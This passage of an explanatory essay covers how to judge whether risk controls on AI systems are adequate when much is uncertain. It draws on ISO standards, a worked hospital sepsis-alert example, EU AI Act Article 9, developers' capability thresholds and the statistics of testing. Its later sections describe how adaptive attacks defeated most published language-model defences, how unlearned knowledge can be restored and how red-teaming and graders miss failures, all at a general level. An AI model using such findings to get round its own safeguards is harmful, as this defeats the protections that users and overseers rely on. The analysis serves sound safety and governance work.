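# Judging whether risk controls on AI systems are adequate when much is uncertain

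## What is being judged, and what is uncertain

A risk control on an AI system, which companies often call a "safeguard", is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, a limit on how many queries a customer may send, a requirement that a nurse confirm an alarm before anyone acts on it, and a procedure for shutting the system down. Before an AI system goes into use, and for as long as it is used, someone has to judge whether its controls are adequate. This could be the developer, a hospital buying the software, or perhaps a regulator with the power to refuse approval. They can err by releasing a system whose controls are inadequate, called wrongful release, or by holding back one whose controls would have been adequate, called wrongful restraint.

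### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary is older than modern AI. Much of it comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, which two international standards federations wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and what chance there is to avoid or limit the damage. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same way. Risk managers often prefer "likelihood" to "probability" because it covers any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged.

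In an invented example used here and later, a hospital installs software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Delayed treatment makes death more likely. The software reads each patient's temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, and alerts a nurse when the pattern suggests sepsis. One hazard is a missed case. The harm is organ damage or death after late treatment, so the severity is high. The likelihood depends on how many patients develop sepsis, how often the software misses a case, and whether a nurse notices the missed case on her rounds. Those rounds are a risk control. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the rounds and every other control in place.

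The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces ISO's vocabulary of risk terms unchanged, includes two notes that matter a good deal for AI: risk controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect, and residual risk can contain unidentified risk. A list of known hazards with a control for each therefore doesn't establish how much risk is left.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry some risk. They advise against using the word where it adds nothing. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" because buyers may take "safety" as a guarantee.

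### The cycle

Guide 51 and ISO's general guideline, *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), describe much the same loop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

In planning, the hospital states what the alert is for (say, adult wards but not the maternity unit), who will use it, and how much risk it will accept. Identification is the search for what could go wrong, such as missed cases, a laboratory feed that drops out overnight, or false alarms so frequent that staff stop looking at them. Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of each. Evaluation compares those estimates with the limits set in planning. If the risk is too high, the hospital moves to mitigation, where it adds or changes a control. It then repeats the process, because a control can bring risks of its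 own. For example, making the alert more sensitive catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms.

Guide 51 also ranks the controls, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because a property built into the product is likely to last, while guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may not follow the instructions.

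ISO 31000 is broader and looser. It covers any risk to an organisation's objectives, including financial risks, and ISO offers it as guidance, so companies cannot be certified to it. As of January 2026, a revision had reached the committee-draft stage.

### Three judgements inside "adequate"

Someone who calls controls adequate is judging how much risk remains, how sure anyone can be of that, and how much risk is tolerable. People often confuse these three judgments, but simple arithmetic shows how they differ.

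Suppose one hospital tests the alert on the records of 20 patients who had sepsis, and the alert misses one. Another hospital tests the same software on 200 such patients, and it misses ten. The best estimate of the miss rate is 5% in both tests. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true miss rates that fit the data, runs from about 0.1% to 25% in the small test and from about 2.4% to 9% in the large one. If both hospitals will tolerate a miss rate of up to 10%, only the large test supports going ahead, even though the best estimates are the same. Neither test would support going ahead at a hospital with a limit of 2%.

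Statisticians and engineers can estimate the remaining risk and assess how reliable the estimate is. How much risk is tolerable depends, according to ISO/IEC, on "the current values of society", which test data cannot determine. A developer who reports that testers found no harmful outputs provides some evidence about the remaining risk, without establishing how hard the testers looked or how much risk would be too much.

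ISO asks analysts to consider confidence levels and the effectiveness of existing controls, and to tell decision-makers what they have assumed. One response to low confidence is to add a safety margin, which is protection beyond what the best estimate requires. Another is to apply the precautionary principle, a family of principles holding that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protecting against it.

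### Known odds and unknown odds

The two hospitals could calculate those intervals because they had many sepsis patients. Much of what worries people about AI has too few cases for such a calculation. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The safety standards use "risk" for both. Here, "risk" keeps its Guide 51 meaning, and "uncertainty" refers to cases where the odds are unknown.

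Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. He allowed that even true uncertainties show some regularity once someone groups them by a common feature. He also observed that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other odds. He thought sensible people seldom regard one case as wholly isolated, except where a whole fortune or a life depends on it.

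Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, apply the distinction to AI. They put a fair die at one end, where the player knows every outcome and its probability. Most real systems sit further along, where an analyst can still give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. An analyst may be able to do this for a system that works on explicit symbols in a controlled setting, but often can't for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to tasks the developer never trained them for. For example, anyone can foresee that a user will trick a code-writing model into producing malware, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to assign a probability to this before the model is in wide use.

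Wide use eventually produces data, which should reduce some of this uncertainty, but how fast depends on what people record. Public databases of AI incidents rely largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may be skewed towards the events that drew the most attention, rather than the most likely or the most severe. Counting the entries in such a database doesn't show how often incidents happen.

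### Four sources of doubt

Uncertainty about an AI system usually concerns what it can do, whether its controls work, how people will use it, and how it or the world around it will change.

Testers can underestimate a model's ability by giving it less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will later have. Small changes in the wording of a test can also shift the result. Many controls are recent, and some have no sustained record in real use. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. These attacks show that the controls can fail, though the total alone doesn't give a failure rate.

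It is hard to predict how an AI system will be used, because people use tools in ways the maker never planned. Guide 51 requires attention to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but most organisations that build or deploy AI do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The remaining difficulty is that the system and its surroundings change, for example when a developer connects the model to new tools, attackers share methods, or a hospital starts admitting sicker patients than those in the test.

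Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should include a safety margin that allows for changes in the source of the risk, limits in the assessment, and people circumventing or switching off controls. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave this margin out.

### One alert, built three ways

How much of this doubt a reviewer can remove depends on how the system works. The hospital might, for example, be choosing among three versions of its sepsis alert.

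In the fixed rule-based version, doctors write the rules for when to alert, such as when temperature is above 38.3 °C, heart rate is above 90 and systolic blood pressure is below 100. The rules change only when someone edits them. A reviewer can read every rule, work out exactly why the alert fired for a given patient, and spot some gaps just by reading. For instance, beta blockers slow the heart, so a patient taking them may have sepsis without their heart rate ever going above 90. But the reviewer needs patient records to find out how many real cases the rules catch.

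Engineers fit the frozen learned model to the records of past patients, and its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, do not change after release. The reviewer can examine where the training records came from, test the model on patients whose records were not used in training, and break the results down by age, sex or medication. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, will confirm that the version on the ward is the one that passed the tests. But the reviewer cannot read the parameters the way they could read rules. This model may also have the gap for patients on beta blockers, and the reviewer will probably find it only if they think to test for it.

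The self-learning version, which regulators also call "adaptive" or "self-evolving", starts from the same model and keeps adjusting its parameters using data from new patients. What the reviewer learns about it may therefore stop being true. The beta-blocker gap might be absent in March and present in June. So the reviewer also has to inspect the updating procedure: which records it uses, how much one update can change the model, what tests an update must pass before it reaches patients, and whether the hospital can go back to last week's version.

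Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly belong with the frozen learned models, because a conversation does not ordinarily change their parameters. But a chatbot's answers can still change in three ways. A memory feature stores notes from earlier conversations and feeds them back in as input, so the same question can get a different answer next month with the same parameters. Tools such as web search make the output depend on pages that other people edit. Developers also often replace the model behind a product name, so a test report may describe an earlier version. A reviewer therefore needs to know which model ran, which tools it had, and what was in its memory.

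### Where general-purpose models strain the standards

The existing AI standards were largely written for narrow AI, roughly the kind of system the sepsis alert is, with one job. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature stage by stage for "frontier" AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, and identified about forty open problems.

The difficulties begin in planning, which requires defining the system's intended use and boundary. A general-purpose model has countless uses. Its boundary is also hard to define, because a company that retrains the model on its own data is both a user and a producer, and no standard method exists for listing who depends on whom. Identifying risks is similarly difficult. A classic technique applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of an industrial plant, which suits a pipe with a known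 flow better than a model that may be used both to draft contracts and to debug code. At the analysis stage, developers rely on tests of ability, although ability is only one component of risk.

Guide 51's ranking of controls is also hard to apply to AI systems. The closest equivalent to inherently safe design is filtering the training data so that a model never acquires dangerous knowledge. Evidence so far suggests that this can work for complex scientific subjects but fails for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Methods for removing knowledge after training usually only suppress it, and determined users can bring it back. Developers therefore depend heavily on filters and monitoring, which are guards of the kind that Guide 51 ranks second because they can fail.

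The older standards are still useful. Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems they identify into missing scientific consensus, poor fit with established risk management, and failure to apply what people already agree on. The neglect of misuse scenarios falls under the last heading, so the remedy is to do what the standards ask. The effectiveness of controls falls under missing consensus, which is more worrying, since an organisation can follow the whole procedure and still not know how well its controls work. The paper identifies problems without proposing solutions, and a long list of open questions doesn't show that any particular system is dangerous.

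Lawmakers have faced the same difficulty. The EU built its AI Act on product-safety law, and when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators responded by adding a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the phrase stands in for not knowing what these models will do. In finance, where the term has a longer history, it refers to failures that economists have documented, such as the 2008 mortgage crisis, whereas for AI models it covers harms that are still largely speculative. Carey supports regulating these models but objects that the Act lets the companies that build them decide much of what the risk consists of.

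## How much remaining risk counts as acceptable

To judge whether residual risk is acceptable, reviewers have to compare an estimate of it with an acceptance criterion, the stated level or test that separates tolerable risk from intolerable risk. Safety regulators in different industries have developed several kinds of criteria. Each requires different evidence, so reviewers need to know which one applies before deciding what to look for.

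### Kinds of acceptance criterion

The simplest standard for acceptable risk is a numerical limit. In US aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". The reviewer must check whether the estimated risk is below the limit and how far off the estimate could be. This is hard when the limit is very low. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours, so engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts.

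A rule that developers must reduce risk "as far as possible" sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. On a strict reading, the reviewer looks for any further control that is technically available and would make the system safer, and if one exists, the developer must add it regardless of cost.

Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the developer must add a control unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Let C be the cost of a control and B the value of the harm it would prevent. Under ordinary cost–benefit analysis, the developer should add the control when C is less than B. Under ALARP, the developer must add it unless C is greater than k × B, where k is well above one. The principle doesn't specify k, so a regulator has to judge what counts as grossly disproportionate. The reviewer needs to see the controls that the developer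 rejected, with the cost and likely effect of each.

The UK's nuclear regulator works this way. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and describes British nuclear regulation as mostly qualitative, with the regulator judging each plant individually. But the two British figures above still set limits, since risk above the higher figure is too high to justify and risk below the lower one is low enough to leave alone. The ALARP test applies in between.

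A reviewer can also compare a new system with existing practice. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system carry no more risk than the current state of the art. The reviewer then doesn't have to defend an absolute risk limit, but does need good data on the old system, and those data may not exist. For example, a hospital about to install a sepsis alert may never have counted the cases its nurses missed.

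AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what is already available. A developer might argue that a chatbot's instructions for picking a lock add almost no risk because anyone can find a video. This argument is often sound, and it would be wrong to hold back a model that adds no risk. But the result depends on the baseline, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, developers use different ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a company accepts any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk of the one before. After eight releases, the risk could have more than doubled, although every release passed. The same can happen when two companies use each other's models as the baseline. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in a particular year, would prevent this.

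### The sepsis alert under two criteria

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example treats 400 patients with sepsis a year. The alert misses 5% of them, or 20 patients. Nurses on their rounds notice 12 of those in time, and the other eight get treatment late. The hospital has set a limit of ten late treatments a year from such misses, so the alert passes on the best estimate.

Under ALARP, the hospital's controls are inadequate until it adds a repeat blood test for borderline patients, even though it has already met its limit. The test would cost £60,000 a year and catch four of the eight. If one in four late-treated patients dies, it would prevent about one death a year. The hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, so the cost is 3% of the benefit, which is far from disproportionate.

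The alert can also satisfy ALARP and still fail a fixed limit. With the blood test in place, four late treatments a year remain, so a second hospital of the same size with a limit of two would have to refuse the alert. The only control left, a specialist doctor on every ward day and night, would cost £15 million a year. The doctors would catch three of the four remaining cases and so prevent 0.75 deaths a year, worth £1.5 million on the same valuation. A reviewer would probably call a cost of ten times the benefit grossly disproportionate, so the alert would satisfy ALARP without them. A strict "as far as possible" rule would still require the doctors.

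All of this treats the 5% miss rate as exact, but the larger test in the earlier example put the true rate between about 2.4% and 9%. At 9%, the alert misses 36 patients and, if nurses still notice 60% of them, about 14 get treatment late, which is over the first hospital's limit. If the hospital wants a safety margin, it could decide before the test that it must stay within its limit even at the upper end of the interval. If it decided afterwards, it would be tempting to choose whichever figure gave the answer it wanted.

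### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include software for grading exams, sifting job applications, scoring credit and deciding who is eligible for welfare, as well as AI in the safety components of medical devices and machinery. Article 9 requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system, to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against them, in much the same order as Guide 51's ranking, starting with design.

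The residual risk from each hazard must be "judged to be acceptable". The overall residual risk must be too, because small risks add up. If a machine has ten independent hazards and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone in a year, the chance of at least one injury is about one in a hundred.

Article 9 does not set a level at which a risk becomes acceptable, and its drafting history partly explains this vagueness. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces that phrase to EU law on medical devices, which defines it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The proposal left that definition out.

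In 2010 the European Commission had already objected that the international standard on risk management for medical devices treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ISO then clarified that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce every risk without regard to economic considerations. The industry group for device certifiers reported that this left it unclear when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep weighing costs but to put the calculation in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this close to circular, since "state of the art" seems to mean little more than current good practice.

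During the negotiations, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, wanted to confine the duty to the risks "most likely to occur", which could have excluded rare disasters. The European Parliament preferred "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and wanted residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". It also proposed weighing measures against the system's benefits. The final Act adopted Parliament's limit to reasonably foreseeable risks and replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible". But it omitted the word "reasonably" before "judged" and the explicit weighing of benefits. The final Act is looser than the draft, but it is unclear by how much.

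Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a form of ALARP, under which providers must keep reducing risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate. This is an interpretation, since Article 9 mentions neither cost nor disproportion. The choice of reading matters if, for example, a feasible control costs €3 million and would prevent €2 million worth of harm. A strict duty to do everything feasible would require the control, but ordinary cost–benefit analysis would not. ALARP probably would, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

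A reasonableness standard weakens protection in one sense, because a provider may then leave in place a risk that it could have removed. The people who bear that risk, such as job applicants, are usually not the ones who save the money. Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that a duty that ignores cost only appears stricter. A developer can always add one more control, so every developer stops somewhere, and a rule that forbids mentioning cost encourages it to hide why it stopped. They argue that a reasonableness standard would bring those reasons into the open and is compatible with a precautionary approach.

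The history of medical-device regulation supports Fraser and Bello y Villarino's view that the strict rule creates confusion and a temptation to conceal. It doesn't show whether the rule protected patients better or worse. Open costings also help only if someone outside the company reads them and can object to the prices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want detailed guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected.

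Harm is hardest to value when it is to someone's rights. Suppose a city uses software to pick out welfare claims for investigation, and the software wrongly flags 3% of disabled claimants but 2% of everyone else. The Act doesn't settle whether the extra percentage point is acceptable because, as Teichmann points out, it has no numerical thresholds for bias or loss of privacy. It leaves developers to make the first choices in their designs, and standards bodies and regulators to work out measures and levels over time. ALARP won't settle it either unless someone decides how much weight to give the harm of a wrongful investigation.

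None of these duties yet binds providers of high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the date for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The date for other high-risk systems, which would probably include a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device, is August 2028. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

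The amendment changed the dates of the risk-management duty but not its substance. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and complains that the EU only gave itself more time. Someone who thinks Article 9 is too vague could make the same complaint, since the delay doesn't define "acceptable".

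### Risk limits and capability thresholds

General-purpose models come under separate rules in the EU's AI Act. Developers may sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code requires them to set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. A developer estimates the risk, adds a safety margin and compares the result with its criteria. If the risk is too high, the developer must either add controls and assess the risk again, or withhold or withdraw the model. If it goes ahead, it must explain why in a report on the model.

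Developers can leave room for later changes, weak testing and failed controls by acting before a model reaches the level of concern. For example, if a model would need stronger controls once it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, the developer could introduce them at 35%. The 15-point gap is useful only if it reflects how much testers typically miss and how much ability better tools typically add.

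According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code lets a developer express the estimate as a probability distribution, a range of financial damage, or just a label such as "moderate" or "critical". The developer also writes the criteria and may define tiers of risk by what a model can do. This allows what most frontier developers already do, which is to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they say stronger risk controls are needed.

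Developers have a good reason to use capability thresholds in place of risk limits. A risk limit requires an estimate of how often harm will happen and how bad it will be, and for some of the worst outcomes, such as humans losing control of an AI system, there is no historical record to estimate from. By contrast, a developer can test a model's capabilities before release. With a threshold, the developer also knows what to prepare for, although Anthropic has had difficulty telling whether a model had crossed one.

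Developers attach different consequences to crossing their thresholds. Under Meta's 2025 framework, crossing some thresholds meant that the company would not release the model or would stop developing it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks mostly used thresholds as successive levels, each requiring a further set of safety and security measures. So if two companies' models are both "below threshold", an outsider can't infer that they carry similar risk.

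A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people would try to misuse a model. Suppose that 2% of the criminal groups that try a certain kind of attack on hospital computers succeed, and that 5% would with a new model's help. If 1,000 groups try each year and all of them use the model, successful attacks rise from 20 a year to 50. If only ten try each year, the same model raises the number from 0.2 to 0.5, or about one extra successful attack every three years.

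The number of groups may also grow, because easier attacks attract more attackers. If 1,500 groups try, 75 attacks succeed. Conversely, a filter that denied the model's help to nine in ten of the original 1,000 groups would cut the extra attacks from 30 to three. A threshold based only on the model's ability doesn't account for the number of attackers, the effect of risk controls, or the damage a successful attack does. Such a threshold can trigger stronger controls but cannot establish that they are strong enough.

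Ziosi and colleagues similarly object that once a company stops tying its criteria to concrete accidents, it becomes harder to justify any particular control or decide how strong it should be. They add that tests of ability may miss some harms, such as discrimination. A model that isn't especially capable can still rank job applicants unfairly.

Researchers have proposed linking thresholds to harm by modelling specific scenarios step by step and estimating what would happen without AI. This would make the criteria easier to defend, though the probabilities in such a model may still be guesses. Capability thresholds seem reasonable as an early warning that a developer needs to examine the risk more closely, but they are a poor substitute for an acceptance criterion.

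Adding up the risks of a general-purpose model is harder still. Safety engineers sometimes accept an increase in one risk if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. For a general-purpose model, this could mean accepting more discrimination in exchange for fewer successful cyberattacks, and there is no agreed unit for comparing the two. Developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately, and whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release is still unsettled.

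### Who may set the level

In all four industries that Behrens and Özcan examined, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it. The US limit on the chance of damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. Both countries have long experience of nuclear power, so the difference suggests that the acceptable level is partly a political choice.

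AI developers have mostly set their own limits on acceptable risk. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early guide to good practice, encouraged this by proposing that companies specify their risk thresholds in advance. The case for this is that developers know their models best, and a threshold fixed in law could be out of date within months. But developers earn the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm, and they can choose the baseline that makes their model look safest.

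Deciding how many deaths or successful attacks a society will tolerate requires no special knowledge of how a model works, but deciding whether a given model stays within that level does. Other industries separate the two jobs. The government sets the level, and the company produces the evidence.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect. Aviation regulators can check their limits against decades of accident records, but if a government required the yearly chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe to stay below one in a million, nobody could currently show convincingly that a model met that limit. Behrens and Özcan acknowledge that no other sector shares all of advanced AI's key features. Even so, a publicly stated limit would give developers and their critics the same standard to argue about.

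A committee of British MPs reached a similar view about responsibility on 18 November 2026, concluding that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. Most concern powers to inspect, verify and intervene, but the first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds", meaning the lack of a public standard. Companies have thresholds of their own, but the UK has no legislation on frontier AI that would hold them to anyone else's.

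The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI when MPs questioned him on 30 November (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*): human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and developing AI for good. Burnham described them as the start of a conversation, and none of them sets a level of acceptable risk. Under the principle of independent verification, independent experts would check whether developers are managing risks effectively. Until a government defines what is acceptable, those experts will have to use the developer's own threshold or set their own.

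## What testing can show about a risk control

Much of the evidence that a system stays within the limit on residual risk comes from testing. A control that never fails in testing can still fail in use, because the result only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. That bound depends on how many trials the testers ran and how closely the trials resembled real use.

### What a clean test rules out

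Suppose a filter has the same unknown chance, p, of failing on each request, independent of whether it fails on others. The chance that it handles n requests in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. A long clean run is unlikely if p is large, so statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run of n requests less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

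If a control passes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A developer who sends the filter 10,000 requests without a failure can therefore rule out failure rates above 3 in 10,000. If the product receives 100 million such requests a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but this test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

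The same formula works for small tests. If the hospital's sepsis alert caught all 20 patients with sepsis in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%. The hospital would need 29 patients without a miss to bring that upper limit below 10%, and 149 to bring it below 2%. A single failure in 10,000 trials raises the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

Showing by testing that a system meets the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years to complete them, with no change to the design in the meantime.

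### Why testing struggles with rare failures

Engineers ran into this problem when software began to control aircraft and reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

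Even if engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, testing can take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to about 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

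Testing and fixing a system brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates this with test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time increased by a factor of nearly 12, but the estimated time to the next failure increased by a factor of only 3.6. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so test results from before the fix don't fully apply to the system after it.

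The same question arose for driverless cars. In the United States, human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula to calculate that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

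That is the most favourable case, in which nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If deaths occurred at the same rate as with human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The required distance also depends on how much confidence people demand. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for a component. At that level, the required distance would fall from 275 million miles to about 64 million, while at 99% it would rise to more than 420 million.

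Kalra and Paddock's results are more encouraging for common harms. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that driverless cars crash no more often. Testing is therefore best at measuring frequent, mostly minor failures, while people who worry about AI tend to worry most about rare, severe ones. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that the cars' safety may be impossible to measure accurately until a great many of them are on the road, so the public would take part in the test.

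### What prior knowledge can add

The 3/n bound does not take into account what a reviewer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics lets the reviewer start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini worked through the case of an observer who starts with no knowledge. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%.

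Prior knowledge improves these odds, but a claim that a system is very reliable has to rest almost entirely on it. In the simplest version of the model, a prior belief counts as hours that the system has already run without failing. To claim even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only 1,000, an engineer must start with a belief worth 999,000 hours. The test then adds very little, so the reviewer should ask where the belief came from.

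A developer's record could also provide evidence of safety. If a method has produced n safe products out of n, and the reviewer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next product is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe releases out of five, the sixth therefore has a one-in-seven chance of being unsafe. This estimate assumes that the sixth release resembles the other five, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may leave out something about the world in which the program runs.

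Developers may also add a second control and multiply the failure rates. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But some requests are harder for any filter. If one request in ten is hard, and each filter misses 9.1% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest, each still misses 1% overall, but both miss about 8 in 10,000. In experiments with separately written versions of the same program, having several versions likewise helped, but much less than independence would imply.

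Conservative Bayesian methods are useful when an expert can defend one statement about a system but not a full set of probabilities. They assume the worst case that fits the expert's statement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) formalizes this kind of reasoning. For example, if an expert is 99% sure that a filter fails on no more than 1 request in 10,000, the worst case before any testing is a 1% chance that the filter always fails. The chance of failure on the next request is then about 1%.

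A modest test then makes a large difference. A thousand trials without a failure rule out the filter that always fails and lower the worst-case chance of failure to about 1.04 in 10,000. Without the expert's judgment, the same trials would only have ruled out failure rates above 30 in 10,000. If the expert had been only 50% sure, the worst case after the test would have been about 3.8 in 10,000. Well-grounded confidence improves the result, but the method can't supply the grounds for it. It is hard to see what would justify 99% confidence in a new filter that attackers have barely begun to attack.

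### Cheap trials and the assumptions behind them

AI developers have a large advantage over carmakers because each trial costs them very little. A company can send a language model millions of requests overnight, and 3 million trials without a failure would lower the ceiling on the failure rate to one in a million.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and thought its message still held. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests of software feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted and whether whatever judged the outputs could tell a right one from a wrong one.

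They also said that the limit on validating software depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can validate software beyond a fixed figure such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Where the evidence falls short of the requirement, they wanted the decision-makers to admit it, and then either go ahead with limited confidence, hold the system back, or openly accept a weaker requirement.

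Developers often use another model to grade an AI system's answers, and the grader can miss harmful ones. If it misses one harmful answer in five at random, a clean report on 10,000 trials supports an upper limit of 3.75 harmful answers per 10,000 instead of 3, which is a small correction. A grader that always misses one particular kind of harm is a much bigger problem, because no number of extra trials will reveal that harm.

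### Attackers look for the input that fails

The 3/n bound applies only to future requests that resemble the test requests, and attackers deliberately look for requests that don't. If a filter's true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, even an attacker who guesses blindly has a 95% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, and may then share the successful input with thousands of other people. Real attackers do better because they learn from each attempt.

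*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The earlier reports may have been accurate for the attacks tried, but they gave almost no information about what a determined opponent could do.

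Developers therefore use red teams, people who attack a system on purpose before release. A reviewer learns for certain that the control can fail if a red team succeeds, but learns much less if it doesn't. Suppose ten testers each spend a week attacking a filter and none gets through. If we apply the zero-failure formula to people instead of requests, up to 26% of similarly skilled people could still succeed in a week. After release, some attackers will be more skilled than the testers, and many will have more than a week.

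The details of a red-team exercise matter as much as its result. A reviewer needs to know how many people took part, how long they had, whether they could see how the control worked, and whether they kept trying after the developer fixed what they found.

### Use differs from the test

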